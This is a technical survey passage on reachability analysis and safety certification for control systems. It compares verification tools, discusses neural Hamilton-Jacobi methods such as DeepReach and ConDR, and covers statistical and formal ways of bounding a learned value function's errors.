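| Problem | Variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: heat in a block | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Linear: heat in a block | 125,000 | 1,193 | 3,180 (sampled moments only) |
| Linear: heat in a block | 1,000,000 | not solved | not solved |
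| Linear: beam, changing load | 2,000 | 68 | 869 |
| Linear: random system | 100 | 37 | 779 |
| Linear: random system | 5,000 | 27 | not solved |
| Nonlinear: spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 35 | 110 |
| Nonlinear: enzyme activity | 7 | 242 | 5.1 |
| Nonlinear: car in traffic | 10 | 150 | 168 (constant disturbances) |

The result with 125,000 variables is less impressive than it looks. Only the initial temperature of one heated region is uncertain, so the starting set is a line segment, and it remains one because the system is linear and has no inputs. The tools also only have to bound the temperature at the centre of the block. The random systems are better evidence of what an ordinary user can expect. They have five uncertain inputs and a box of starting states, and the organisers generate them automatically so that developers can't tune their tools in advance.

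In the traffic problem, a controller steers a car along a planned path despite measurement errors and disturbances. Five variables describe the car and five describe the path. CORA allowed the disturbances to change at any time. JuliaReach doesn't support this, so its developers held each disturbance at an unknown constant value. A changing disturbance can be worse than any constant one, so JuliaReach's "verified" is a weaker guarantee than CORA's, even though the results table lists both as "Yes".

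Sometimes proving a property directly from the equations works better than enclosing the reachable states. In a chemical reaction problem, the three concentrations always add up to 1 because their rates of change sum to zero. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved this in half a second. The other four tools took between 69 and 6,287 seconds to confine the sum to a range narrower than 0.00001.

### Rounding errors

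A sound method can still give an unsound answer if the computer rounds a number the wrong way. Suppose the upper limit of a box starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at each of ten steps. The true limit is 1, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999. If the unsafe set starts at 1, the tool would wrongly report that the system can't reach it.

The remedy for rounding error is to round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. Geretti and colleagues describe rigorous control of rounding in Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach's Taylor models, but don't mention it in their description of CORA. Rounding error is unlikely to matter for a car that stops 4 metres short of a truck. It matters more when the enclosure barely clears the unsafe set, or when the system is unstable and amplifies small errors over many steps.

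## Replacing the grid with a neural network

An engineer can represent V with a neural network instead of a grid. The network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a state and a time remaining and returns a value. In *DeepReach* (2020), Bansal and Tomlin showed how to train such a network without knowing any correct values of V in advance. The method handles nonlinear motion and disturbances, and it doesn't require the system to split into subsystems. But the trained network satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only approximately, and its values can be too high or too low.

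One of Bansal and Tomlin's examples shows why this is worth attempting. One vehicle chases two others, and the three have nine state variables in total. The usual shortcut solves the game for each pair of vehicles and takes the union of the unsafe sets. This misses some unsafe states, because dodging the pursuer may mean hitting the other evader. Training a network on all nine variables revealed additional unsafe states. In a simulation that started from one of these states, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide.

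### Training on the equation itself

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} to be zero everywhere. For a candidate function, the value of this expression at a point is the *residual*. DeepReach begins with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick 65,000 random combinations of state and time remaining.
2. Compute the network's value and slopes at each one. Automatic differentiation gets the slopes by applying the chain rule through the layers, so it needs no neighbouring grid points.
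3. Use the slopes to find the best control and the worst disturbance, which gives H and then the residual.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average size of the residuals.

The equation alone doesn't determine V. For example, a function that equals −100 everywhere satisfies it wherever g is at least −100, because ∂V/∂τ and H are both zero. Only the starting condition, that V equals g when no time remains, rules this function out. DeepReach therefore penalises the network for breaking the condition, and trains it on the condition alone for the first 10,000 steps. Over the next 100,000 steps it gradually extends the time horizon, so that the network learns short horizons before the longer ones that depend on them. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, removing this gradual extension from a later version of the method cut the share of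 states verified as safe for a 13-variable quadrotor from 94 percent to zero.

The network also has to represent slopes well. Many networks are built from straight-line pieces, so their slopes jump from one piece to the next. DeepReach uses sine functions instead, which are smooth. On the three-variable game between two aircraft, it misclassified 0.43 percent of the volume. Networks built from other common functions had mean squared errors about ten times as large.

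### What the cost depends on

DeepReach's network has three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights. Each additional state variable adds only 512 weights to the network but multiplies the size of a grid. Training took 16 hours for the two-aircraft game in three variables and 17 hours for the same game in six, with nearly the same error. The nine-variable chase took 20 hours, and a ten-variable driving problem took 25.

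Paudel and Borquez (2026) write in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* that the computation required depends mainly on the complexity of the value function. The two-aircraft comparison is an easy test of this claim, because the six-variable value function is the three-variable one in different coordinates. Later training times are better evidence. A version of DeepReach guided by simulations took 2.8 hours to train on the 40-variable publisher-subscriber system and 3 hours on the 13-variable quadrotor. Training took 5 hours for a racing car with only seven variables, because the track has complicated edges and the car's equations of motion change with speed.

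Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general. They suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a simple structure that a network can use. A value function that varied in a complicated way along every variable could require a very large network and far more samples.

### Why a small average residual is not enough

DeepReach samples 6.5 billion points over 100,000 training steps. Ignoring time, a three-dimensional grid with that many points would have about 1,870 per variable. A ten-dimensional grid would have fewer than ten per variable, and a 40-dimensional grid fewer than two. Training does not check the network between the sampled points.

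The average can also be small when the errors are large at some of the points that training does sample. For the braking car, the residual is in metres per second. If it is zero at 99.9 percent of states and 1 m/s at the rest, the average is 0.001 m/s. But if the car spends two seconds in the states where the residual is 1 m/s, its computed value can be 2 metres too high.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, prove that for a wide class of Hamilton-Jacobi equations without a disturbance, a small average squared residual does not guarantee a small error in the value function. They recommend minimising the largest residual instead. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that DeepReach's network converges to V if the largest residual goes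 to zero. The proof assumes that V is smooth, but even the two-aircraft tube has sharp edges.

In practice, training can only search sampled points for the largest residual, but this still helps. Hofgard took a network trained for 100,000 steps on the average residual and trained it for 1,000 more on the largest. The tube improved noticeably where the two aircraft face each other, the region where the original network had been least accurate.

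A more basic problem for safety is that DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally. Consider two wrong value functions for the car:

- z − vτ + 3τ², which assumes worst-case braking of 6 m/s²
- z − vτ + 2τ², which assumes worst-case braking of 4 m/s²

The correct function has 2.5τ². At 20 m/s with two seconds remaining, the residuals are +2 and −2, so both functions receive the same penalty. But the first puts the edge of the tube at 28 metres instead of 30, so it classifies some unsafe states as safe. The second puts the edge at 32 metres and is only too cautious, because it classifies some safe states as unsafe.

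Networks sometimes make the dangerous error of classifying unsafe states as safe. Lee and colleagues trained DeepReach on a drone that must stay between a floor and a ceiling, a problem with only three variables, one of which is constant. The drone crashed from 81 percent of the states that the network classified as safe. The training loss may not reveal such failures, because it can be low even when the learned function is far from V.

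### Better constraints and better examples

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, build the starting condition into the formula:

V = g + τN

Here N is the network's output. V now equals g when τ is zero, whatever the weights are. The methods were compared by the share of states that could still be approved after a statistical correction for the network's errors, of the kind in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). The new formula raised this share from 0.4 to 33.4 percent on a rocket-landing problem and from 62.3 to 68.6 percent on a problem with several aircraft.

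But if N is positive, the learned V is greater than g, which the true value never is. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) rules this out by subtracting τ times a quantity that is never negative. Its main contribution, Steer2Reach, changes where training samples are taken. Steer2Reach simulates trajectories using the control and disturbance given by the current network, adds some random noise, and trains at the states along those trajectories. On the 40-variable system, its relative error was 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the simulation-guided version of DeepReach. It did much worse on the racing car, where inaccurate simulations led it to sample the wrong states.

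The simulation-guided version uses *model predictive control*, or MPC. At each chosen state, it simulates 100 random variations of a control plan, keeps the best one and repeats this ten times. The best plan's closest approach to danger gives an approximate value that the network is trained to match. A final stage greatly increases the penalty for calling a state safe when the simulation ended in failure. The method verified 94 percent of states as safe for the quadrotor, compared with 71 percent for plain DeepReach. For the racing car, it verified 76 percent, while DeepReach verified none.

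The error in these approximate values is initially on the safe side. Without a disturbance, no plan found by searching can beat the best possible plan, so the simulated value can't exceed V, apart from small time-step errors. Once the horizon grows, this is no longer guaranteed, because the method simulates only the first 0.2 seconds and takes the rest of the value from the network. The network's output can also be above or below the values it is trained to match.

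*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems with an adversary. One set of simulations searches for the best control while the disturbance follows the network's slopes, and another searches for the worst disturbance while the control follows them. The results are no longer guaranteed to err on the safe side, even for short horizons, because a weak disturbance from the network makes the control look better than it is.

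MADR still improved the results considerably. In a six-variable pursuit game, the true tube filled 7.51 percent of the tested region. MADR's tube filled 7.82 percent and DeepReach's only 4.60 percent, so DeepReach missed at least 39 percent of the unsafe states. DeepReach's reported overlap with the true solution, 0.969, matches the overlap of the *safe* sets, which are so large that missing much of a small tube hardly affects the score.

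Teoh and colleagues also started 100 games just outside the true tube, where a perfect evader would never be caught. Against a pursuer using the grid solution, DeepReach's evader was caught in 71 games and MADR's in 17. Even an evader using the grid solution was caught in 10, so an accurate value function doesn't guarantee a perfect controller near the boundary. With 13 variables, MADR kept a quadrotor safe in wind in 98.9 percent of trajectories. In a 20-variable game between two drones, its evader was caught in at most 7 percent of runs, but no true solution exists for comparison.

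### Solving one time slice at a time

Lee and colleagues' Contract2Reach doesn't train on slopes at all. It divides the horizon into slices and trains a separate set of weights for each, starting where no time remains. In each slice, the value must satisfy

V(τ, x) = min{ g(x), (1 − β)V(τ − Δt, x) + β max_u V(τ, x + f(x, u)Δs) }

Δt is the time between slices, Δs is the length of a short simulated move, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The previous slice supplies V(τ − Δt, x). The current slice appears on both sides of the equation, so the method starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each exact repetition multiplies the largest error by at most β, which is less than 1, so the process has only one possible end point. If Δt and Δs are equal, the error at least halves each time.

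A network can't carry out these repetitions exactly. To make its errors more conservative, Contract2Reach computes a second estimate by simulating the system for several slices under the learned controller. It trains the network on the smaller of the two estimates, so a state has to look safe in both. Like MPC-guided DeepReach, the method doesn't yet handle disturbances.

The table shows Lee and colleagues' results at each method's best learning rate. Each percentage is the share of approved states from which the network's own controller failed.

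| Method | Drone, 3 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Publisher-subscriber, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% |

MPC-guided DeepReach has the best volume-based figures on the 40-variable system. Lee and colleagues also compared the learned and true boundaries on two-dimensional slices through the state space. MPC-guided DeepReach drew the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 percent of slices, compared with 27 percent for Contract2Reach. On some slices, it put every state in the same class. Such slices take up almost none of the 40-dimensional volume, so random testing rarely finds these errors, but a real system might operate there.

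### Training towards the safe side

None of these methods aims for a value function that is deliberately too low. ConDR, which Givens and colleagues published in November 2026, does. It trains the network towards a *subsolution*, a function W that satisfies two inequalities everywhere:

W ≤ g and ∂W/∂τ ≤ H(x, ∇W)

A smooth subsolution can't be greater than V. If the control follows W's slopes, the system's motion changes W at a rate of at least H, whatever the disturbance does. The time remaining also shrinks, which changes W at a rate of −∂W/∂τ. The sum of these rates is never negative, so W never falls below its starting value. Since g is at least W, the system never gets closer to danger than that value. The control can therefore guarantee a score of at least W, and V is the best score it can guarantee.

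ConDR satisfies the first inequality by construction:

V_θ = g − τ ln(1 + e^N)

The learned value V_θ equals g when no time remains. At all other times it is below g, because the logarithm is positive for every N. Both properties hold even before training.

The second inequality has to be learned. Let r = ∂V_θ/∂τ − H, which must not be positive. ConDR aims for r = −ε, where ε is a small safety margin, so that an error smaller than ε still leaves r negative. Its loss has three terms:

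- **r + ε, when this is positive.** This pushes r down to the margin.
- **The smaller of |r + ε| and g − V_θ.** This is small only if r is near its target or V_θ is near g, which stops the network from calling everything unsafe.
- **−(r + ε), when this is positive.** This discourages r from falling far below the margin.

The weights are 1, 1.2 and 0.15. Where V_θ is well below g, an r one unit above the target gives a loss of 2.2, and an r one unit below gives 1.35. The complete loss penalizes errors in both directions, though unequally, so avoiding violations depends largely on the margin ε. Givens and colleagues' tests on the three-variable game confirm this. With ε set to zero, the network violated an inequality at 25.6 percent of sampled points, about the same as DeepReach's 25.3 percent. With ε at 0.02, the figure was 1.2 percent. Without the construction, 9 percent of flights from safe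 starting points ended in a collision, compared with none for the full method.

### What the theorem covers

Let V_ε be the exact solution of the equation with the margin included. Givens and colleagues prove that

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. For the lower bound, subtracting ετ from V lowers its derivative in τ by ε and leaves its other partial derivatives unchanged, so V − ετ is a subsolution of the equation with the margin. The unsafe set of V_ε therefore contains the whole true tube and only states where V is at most ετ.

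For the braking car at 20 m/s, a margin of 0.5 m/s moves the edge of the two-second tube from 30 metres to 31, and the edge of the ten-second tube from 40 metres to 45. The true tube stops growing after four seconds, but the distance added by the margin keeps growing with the horizon.

The theorem applies to the ideal solution V_ε, not to the trained network, which only approximates it. The network's value can exceed V if the second inequality fails anywhere the system might go, including outside the region sampled in training. The learned value exceeded V at about 4 percent of states in the three-variable game and 0.6 percent in the six-variable version. Showing that the network's own tube is sound would require a further check after training.

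### How often ConDR misses unsafe states

Givens and colleagues compared the methods on four systems with a one-second horizon. The three- and six-variable systems are the two-aircraft game in relative and absolute coordinates, respectively. The two larger systems have no adversary. In the nine-variable system, three vehicles cooperate to avoid each other, and in the 13-variable system, a quadrotor avoids a cylinder.

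| Variables | Unsafe states missed: DeepReach | MADR | ConDR | Collisions: no safety controller | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| 9 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| 13 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

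The missed states are given as a percentage of all truly unsafe states, so these figures aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues', which are percentages of approved states. For example, the 2.66 percent of unsafe states that MADR missed would be only about 0.25 percent of the states it approved. ConDR's average for three variables covers five training runs, four of which missed no unsafe state in the test, while the fifth missed about 0.45 percent.

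For the systems with nine and 13 variables, there is no true tube to compare with. The starting states were away from the obstacle but not known to be safe, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. The other evidence is how often the networks violated the inequalities at random points. ConDR violated them at 3 percent of points on both systems, and DeepReach and MADR at 48 or 49 percent.

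ConDR's caution led to more false alarms. In the six-variable game, it labeled 0.65 percent of safe states unsafe, compared with 0.32 percent for DeepReach. Its safety controller intervened about as often as the others, except on the quadrotor, where it acted in 1.4 percent of time steps, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepReach.

ConDR's controller was unreliable even though the unsafe set was nearly complete. When Givens and colleagues also ran the six-variable game from starting points they had confirmed were safe, the controller still collided in 2.1 percent of flights against a simple pursuer and 7.8 percent against one that used a learned strategy. Errors in the network's slopes, which the controller uses to steer, probably caused these collisions.

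The comparison may also overstate ConDR's advantage, because longer training might narrow the gap. On the two smaller systems, every method had 15,000 training steps, whereas Bansal and Tomlin used 110,000 for DeepReach and Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 for their own six-variable game.

An engineer could also make DeepReach more cautious by treating small positive values as unsafe. Givens and colleagues tested this by adjusting each network's threshold until it missed at most 1 percent of unsafe states. ConDR's tube was then slightly smaller than DeepReach's in three variables (8.82 percent of the state space compared with 9.00 percent) and slightly larger in six (7.63 percent compared with 7.60 percent). ConDR's advantage in six variables was that choosing its threshold didn't require the true solution.

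## Certifying a learned value function

A learned value function can be too high anywhere in the state space, even if its average residual is small. Engineers can certify one in two ways. The first is to simulate the network's controller from many random states and use the results to bound the share of approved states that are unsafe. The second is to prove a bound on the network's error that holds at every state, then enlarge the unsafe region by enough to cover that error. Researchers have used the first method on systems with up to 40 variables, but a few of the approved states may still be unsafe. The second method rules this out, but the proof can take hours even for a tiny network on a two-variable system.

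### Simulating the learned controller

The gradient of a learned value function can be used to construct a controller. If the network assigns a state a positive value, that controller should keep a system starting there out of the unsafe set. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) check this by simulation, so they don't need to know the true value function V.

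The check is conservative. Without a disturbance, a state from which the controller survives must be safe, because V is the score of the best plan and can't be lower than the controller's score. If the controller fails, the method treats the state as unsafe, even though a better controller might have survived.

Let c be the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Every state with a learned value above c is then safe, no matter how wrong the network is elsewhere. For example, if the braking car crashes from a state with a learned value of 3 metres but never from one with a higher value, the engineer can approve every state with a learned value above 3 metres.

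Finding c exactly would take a simulation from every state. The procedure estimates it instead:

1. Draw N random states from the region approved so far.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each one.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the level to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 1.
4. If none fails, stop and approve the states above the current level.

Lin and Bansal tried this on a Dubins car that has to avoid a disc of radius 25 centimetres. They deliberately undertrained the network, using 8,000 steps instead of the usual 100,000. With 75,683 simulations per round, the procedure stopped after four rounds at a level of 0.37. The car therefore counts as safe only if the network predicts that it will clear the disc by more than 37 centimetres. The undertraining made the result very cautious but didn't invalidate the guarantee.

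### What epsilon and beta mean

With confidence of at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the approved states are unsafe. β is the risk that an unrepresentative sample made the approved region look safer than it is.

The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the controller fails from more than 0.1 percent of the approved states. Each random state then has less than a 99.9 percent chance of passing, so the chance that all N pass is less than 0.999ᴺ, which is about one in a million when N = 13,809. If 13,809 simulations all succeed, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 0.999999 that at most 0.1 percent of the approved states are unsafe.

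| Largest unsafe share, ε | Simulations needed for β = 10⁻⁶ | Simulations needed for β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| 0.1% | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| 0.01% | 138,149 | 368,396 |

The number of simulations needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Making β ten billion times smaller takes only 2.7 times as many simulations, whereas making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The number doesn't depend on how many state variables there are, so a 40-variable system needs no more simulations than a three-variable one.

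The 2022 procedure gets its figure of 75,683 samples from a looser formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1). The exact calculation needs about half as many. Some surplus is useful, though, because each round is another chance for a bad region to pass by luck. An engineer who uses the exact numbers should divide β by the maximum number of rounds to account for this.

The 0.1 percent applies to a state drawn at random in the same way as the test states. It isn't the probability that a particular state is unsafe, since each state is either safe or unsafe.

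### Allowing some failures

If the test allows no failures, a few bad states can decide the level for the whole region. The follow-up paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, accepts k failures among N simulations and weakens the guarantee to match. The requirement on ε and β becomes

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N simulations. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the case above. If one simulation fails, it takes about 16,700 simulations to bound the failure rate at the same 0.1 percent with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

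This trade can be worthwhile. On a nine-variable problem with three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed safe share of approved states from 99.999 to 99.974 percent enlarged the approved region from 56 to 81 percent of the state space. As many as 0.026 percent of approved states could then be unsafe, compared with 0.001 percent before, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a collision would be.

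The same paper also retrains the network on the scores from simulations, giving errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the usual weight. For a rocket that has to land without entering no-go zones, no region could be certified as 99.99 percent safe with the original network. After retraining, the certified region covered 19 percent of the state space.

Certification can also leave an empty safe set. On the three-variable drone problem in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, 26.2 percent of the state space is truly safe. After certification at ε = 0.001, the network trained with simulated trajectories kept 24.6 percent, nearly as much. Plain DeepReach kept none, and neither did a network trained only to copy simulated values, even though that network's mean squared error was 0.41, compared with 7.81 for DeepReach.

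The follow-up paper derives its formula in two ways, one using scenario optimization and the other using conformal prediction. Scenario optimization imposes a condition on random samples and bounds how often unseen cases will violate it. Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors to build a set of likely outcomes for the next case. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) use an example with only two test states to argue that the conformal derivation is invalid.

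Suppose 30 percent of states are unsafe, and we test two states to try to show that at most 20 percent are. The conformal theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 4 percent, the prediction covers at least 80 percent of new states. This guarantee holds because both test states are unsafe 9 percent of the time, and the prediction is then "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. But 30 percent of states are still unsafe, so the theorem does not prove that at most 20 percent are.

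This objection doesn't change the numbers. Coppola and Mazo recommend standard confidence intervals for a proportion, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval from 1934, whose one-sided upper limit comes from the same formula as above. An engineer can therefore keep the formula and justify it by counting failures. This justification holds only if the region was chosen before the test. Anyone who tries a hundred levels on the same simulations and picks the best should divide β by a hundred.

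### What the percentage leaves out

Even if only 0.1 percent of states are unsafe, they may all lie together. In a 13-variable state space, a box that spans 59 percent of every variable's range fills only 0.1 percent of the volume. With 40 variables, the box can span 84 percent of every range. The controller could therefore fail at a whole type of manoeuvre while the guarantee still holds.

An adversary can look for those states and steer the system into them. An adversary also undermines the test, since each simulation tests the controller against only one disturbance. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* leaves worst-case disturbances to future work. In the six-variable aircraft game, ConDR's controller collided more than three times as often against a learned pursuer as against a simple one, so a certificate based on the simple pursuer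 would have been far too optimistic.

The guarantee also depends on where the test states come from. Suppose a vehicle spends all its time in 1 percent of the approved region. If the unsafe 0.1 percent lies entirely within that part, a tenth of the states there are unsafe.

A safety controller that acts only at the last moment creates this kind of mismatch by design. It takes over at the edge of the approved region, where a small error in the learned value matters most, whereas uniform sampling also tests many states well inside the region. Takeovers therefore probably fail more often than one would expect from ε. An engineer could instead draw the test states from recorded takeovers, taking one per trip to keep them independent. The percentage would then apply to takeovers, as long as the vehicle's use stays the same.

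### Turning a residual bound into a margin

A proof starts from the residual r = ∂V_θ/∂τ − H of the learned value V_θ. If r never exceeds δ metres per second for the braking car, the learned value minus the true value can grow by at most δ metres for every second of the horizon.

Givens and colleagues state this as a corollary. Suppose V_θ is smooth, equals g when no time remains and never exceeds g, and suppose r ≤ δ everywhere. Then

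V_θ ≤ V + δτ

The proof uses the same step as ConDR's theorem. Subtracting δτ from V_θ makes the residual zero or less, so the new function is a subsolution and can't exceed V. With a horizon of T seconds, the true tube therefore lies inside the set where V_θ ≤ δT, and the engineer only has to raise the threshold on V_θ for the unsafe region from 0 to δT.

At 20 m/s with two seconds remaining, the value function computed with braking of 6 m/s² instead of 5 puts the edge of the tube at 28 metres, while the true edge is at 30. Its residual never exceeds 2 m/s over those two seconds, so the correction is 4 metres and the new edge is at 32. The result is sound but 2 metres too cautious, because the correction applies the largest residual throughout, while the actual residual grows from zero to 2 m/s as the horizon lengthens.

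The bound δ has to hold everywhere, but random samples can only bound the fraction of points where the residual exceeds δ, and a trajectory may spend its whole time among those points. Samples would be enough if the engineer also knew how fast the residual can change between them. But in ten dimensions even billions of samples are far apart, so this approach would take as much computation as a grid.

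Givens and colleagues nevertheless calculated a sampled version to compare networks. They used 200,000 random points to find a δ that holds on 99 percent of the domain with confidence 0.999, then enlarged each tube accordingly. They say this isn't a formal certificate. The table gives the size of each enlarged tube as a share of the state space.

| Variables | Sampled δ for ConDR | ConDR | DeepReach | MADR |
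|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 9.7% | 11.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 0.033 | 9.4% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| 9 | 0.054 | 24.7% | 37.9% | 49.1% |
| 13 | 0.158 | 7.1% | 12.4% | 17.0% |

The true tubes fill 8.6 percent of the space in three variables and 7.4 percent in six. Training towards the safe side therefore reduces the correction needed afterwards, and the same should be true of a proved bound.

### Searching the whole domain for a counterexample

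Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a bound that holds everywhere. They use a slightly different form of the equation, ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, and allow the network two kinds of error. When no time remains, V_θ may differ from g by at most ε₁. At all times, the residual may be at most ε₂ in either direction. (These are error sizes, unlike the share ε in the statistical guarantee.) Then

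|V_θ − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ

The error in the learned value is at most ε₁ at the start and grows by at most ε₂ per second. The set of states where V_θ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ therefore contains the true tube, and the set where V_θ ≤ −(ε₁ + ε₂τ) lies inside it.

The paper's own derivation is flawed. It uses two auxiliary value functions. For a system that never moves, the upper one equals g by definition, but the equation it is supposed to satisfy has the solution g + ε₂τ. The bound still holds, because subtracting ε₁ + ε₂τ from V_θ gives a subsolution, as in the corollary, and adding the same quantity gives the bound in the other direction.

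Solanki and colleagues establish ε₁ and ε₂ with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. They write the network and its derivatives as one formula and use the solver to search for any state and time at which an error exceeds its limit. Their solver, dReal, handles sines and exponentials by using guaranteed ranges over small regions. It allows a small numerical tolerance, so a reported counterexample may be spurious, but a finding that none exists is exact.

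When the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes with a tenth of the samples drawn near it, and then the solver searches again. This loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, directs more training to the regions where the network is worst.

The published case study is a double integrator, a point with two state variables whose acceleration is the control. The goal is to enclose the states it can reach within one second from a disc around the origin. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Each total error bound below is ε₁ + ε₂, with 95 percent assigned to the residual.

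| Attempt | Total error bound | Training before the attempt | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | proved |
| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | proved |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | proved |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

The first network met the 0.30 threshold but not 0.27. After retraining, it met 0.27 and then 0.243. Further training couldn't get the loss below 0.2187, even on sampled points. Counterexamples took seconds or minutes to find, while proofs took up to an hour and a half because a proof has to rule out counterexamples across the entire domain.

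An error bound of 0.243 widens the certified set considerably. The starting disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, has a radius of 0.71. If the network were exact, moving the level by 0.243 would give the states reachable from a disc of radius 0.86. The network's output may also be too low by 0.243, so in the worst case the certified set is as large as if the disc had a radius of 0.99. The caption of the paper's plot gives the starting radius as 0.25 instead. For a disc that small, the shift alone would more than double the radius.

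A safety guarantee needs only one side of this bound. A learned value that is too low doesn't compromise soundness, so an engineer could skip the queries for residuals far below zero. The searched domain matters more because, as with ConDR, the bound has to hold everywhere the system can go before the horizon ends.

### Using verifiers built for neural networks

A general-purpose solver like dReal struggles as the formula grows, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the size of the network. Several groups have turned to methods designed for neural networks, which compute guaranteed ranges for the values at each layer in turn. A residual is harder to bound this way than the network's output because it contains the network's derivatives. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) describes a framework, ∂-CROWN, that first bounds the partial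 derivatives and then uses those bounds to bound the residual.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to barrier functions. A control barrier function B is positive or zero on a region inside the safe set. At every state in that region, some control must keep B from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. The system can then stay in the region forever. This condition has no time horizon, so error does not accumulate over time, but the network has to satisfy the condition exactly.

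The condition multiplies the slopes of B by the speeds of the state variables. To keep the bounds simple, the method replaces each product with a linear expression that can't exceed it. If a slope s is between 1 and 2 and a speed v is between 3 and 5, then sv is at least 3s + v − 3. At s = 1.5 and v = 4, this bound is 5.5, while the true product is 6. Such gaps can make a valid barrier function fail the check, so the method divides the region into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. Graphics processors can check many pieces at once. In Vertovec and colleagues' experiments, the method verified larger networks than SMT-based tools could. But their formulation doesn't include disturbances, and covering the state space with pieces gets harder as variables are added.

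In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) fix the controller in advance, so the verifier has to prove only that every approved state is safe and that one step of this controller never leads out of the approved region. They use mixed-integer programming, which represents each neuron's on or off state as a whole-number variable.

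Clement and colleagues search for counterexamples more thoroughly before verification, because a failed verification wastes a lot of computation. Earlier training methods searched near individual states and could miss failures elsewhere. Clement and colleagues train a collection of decision trees to map whole regions where the conditions fail, then draw training examples from those regions. This shortened certification on every benchmark they tested and generally enlarged the certified region. They also used one of the networks as a safety filter on a small racing car. The filter predicts the next state and switches to the fixed controller if the planned action would take the car out of the approved region. The car had no safety violations on a real track.

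The proof covers only a neural network model of the car. The theorem assumes that this model matches the car's real motion exactly throughout the approved region. A network built from straight-line pieces can't do that, so a full guarantee would also need a proved bound on the modelling error.

CARe's published proof covers two state variables and a network of 16 neurons, which is still far short of the largest learned value function discussed here, with 40 variables and 1,536 neurons. The guarantee for that larger function is statistical, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

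Decomposition could narrow this gap for systems that split into self-contained subsystems and whose unsafe set is an intersection. An engineer could train a small network for each subsystem, prove a bound for each one and enlarge each tube to account for its bound. The intersection of the back-projections would then contain the true tube of the whole system, as it does with tubes computed on grids.

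## Joining separately verified components through contracts

An emergency braking system might consist of a camera, a neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, a controller and the brakes. An engineer can't simply split this system by its state variables, because nobody has equations for what the network does with every possible image. The engineer can instead verify each component separately and join the results through *contracts*. A contract is a guarantee about a component's outputs, given an assumption about its inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because a faithful model of the whole system is generally too complex to verify.

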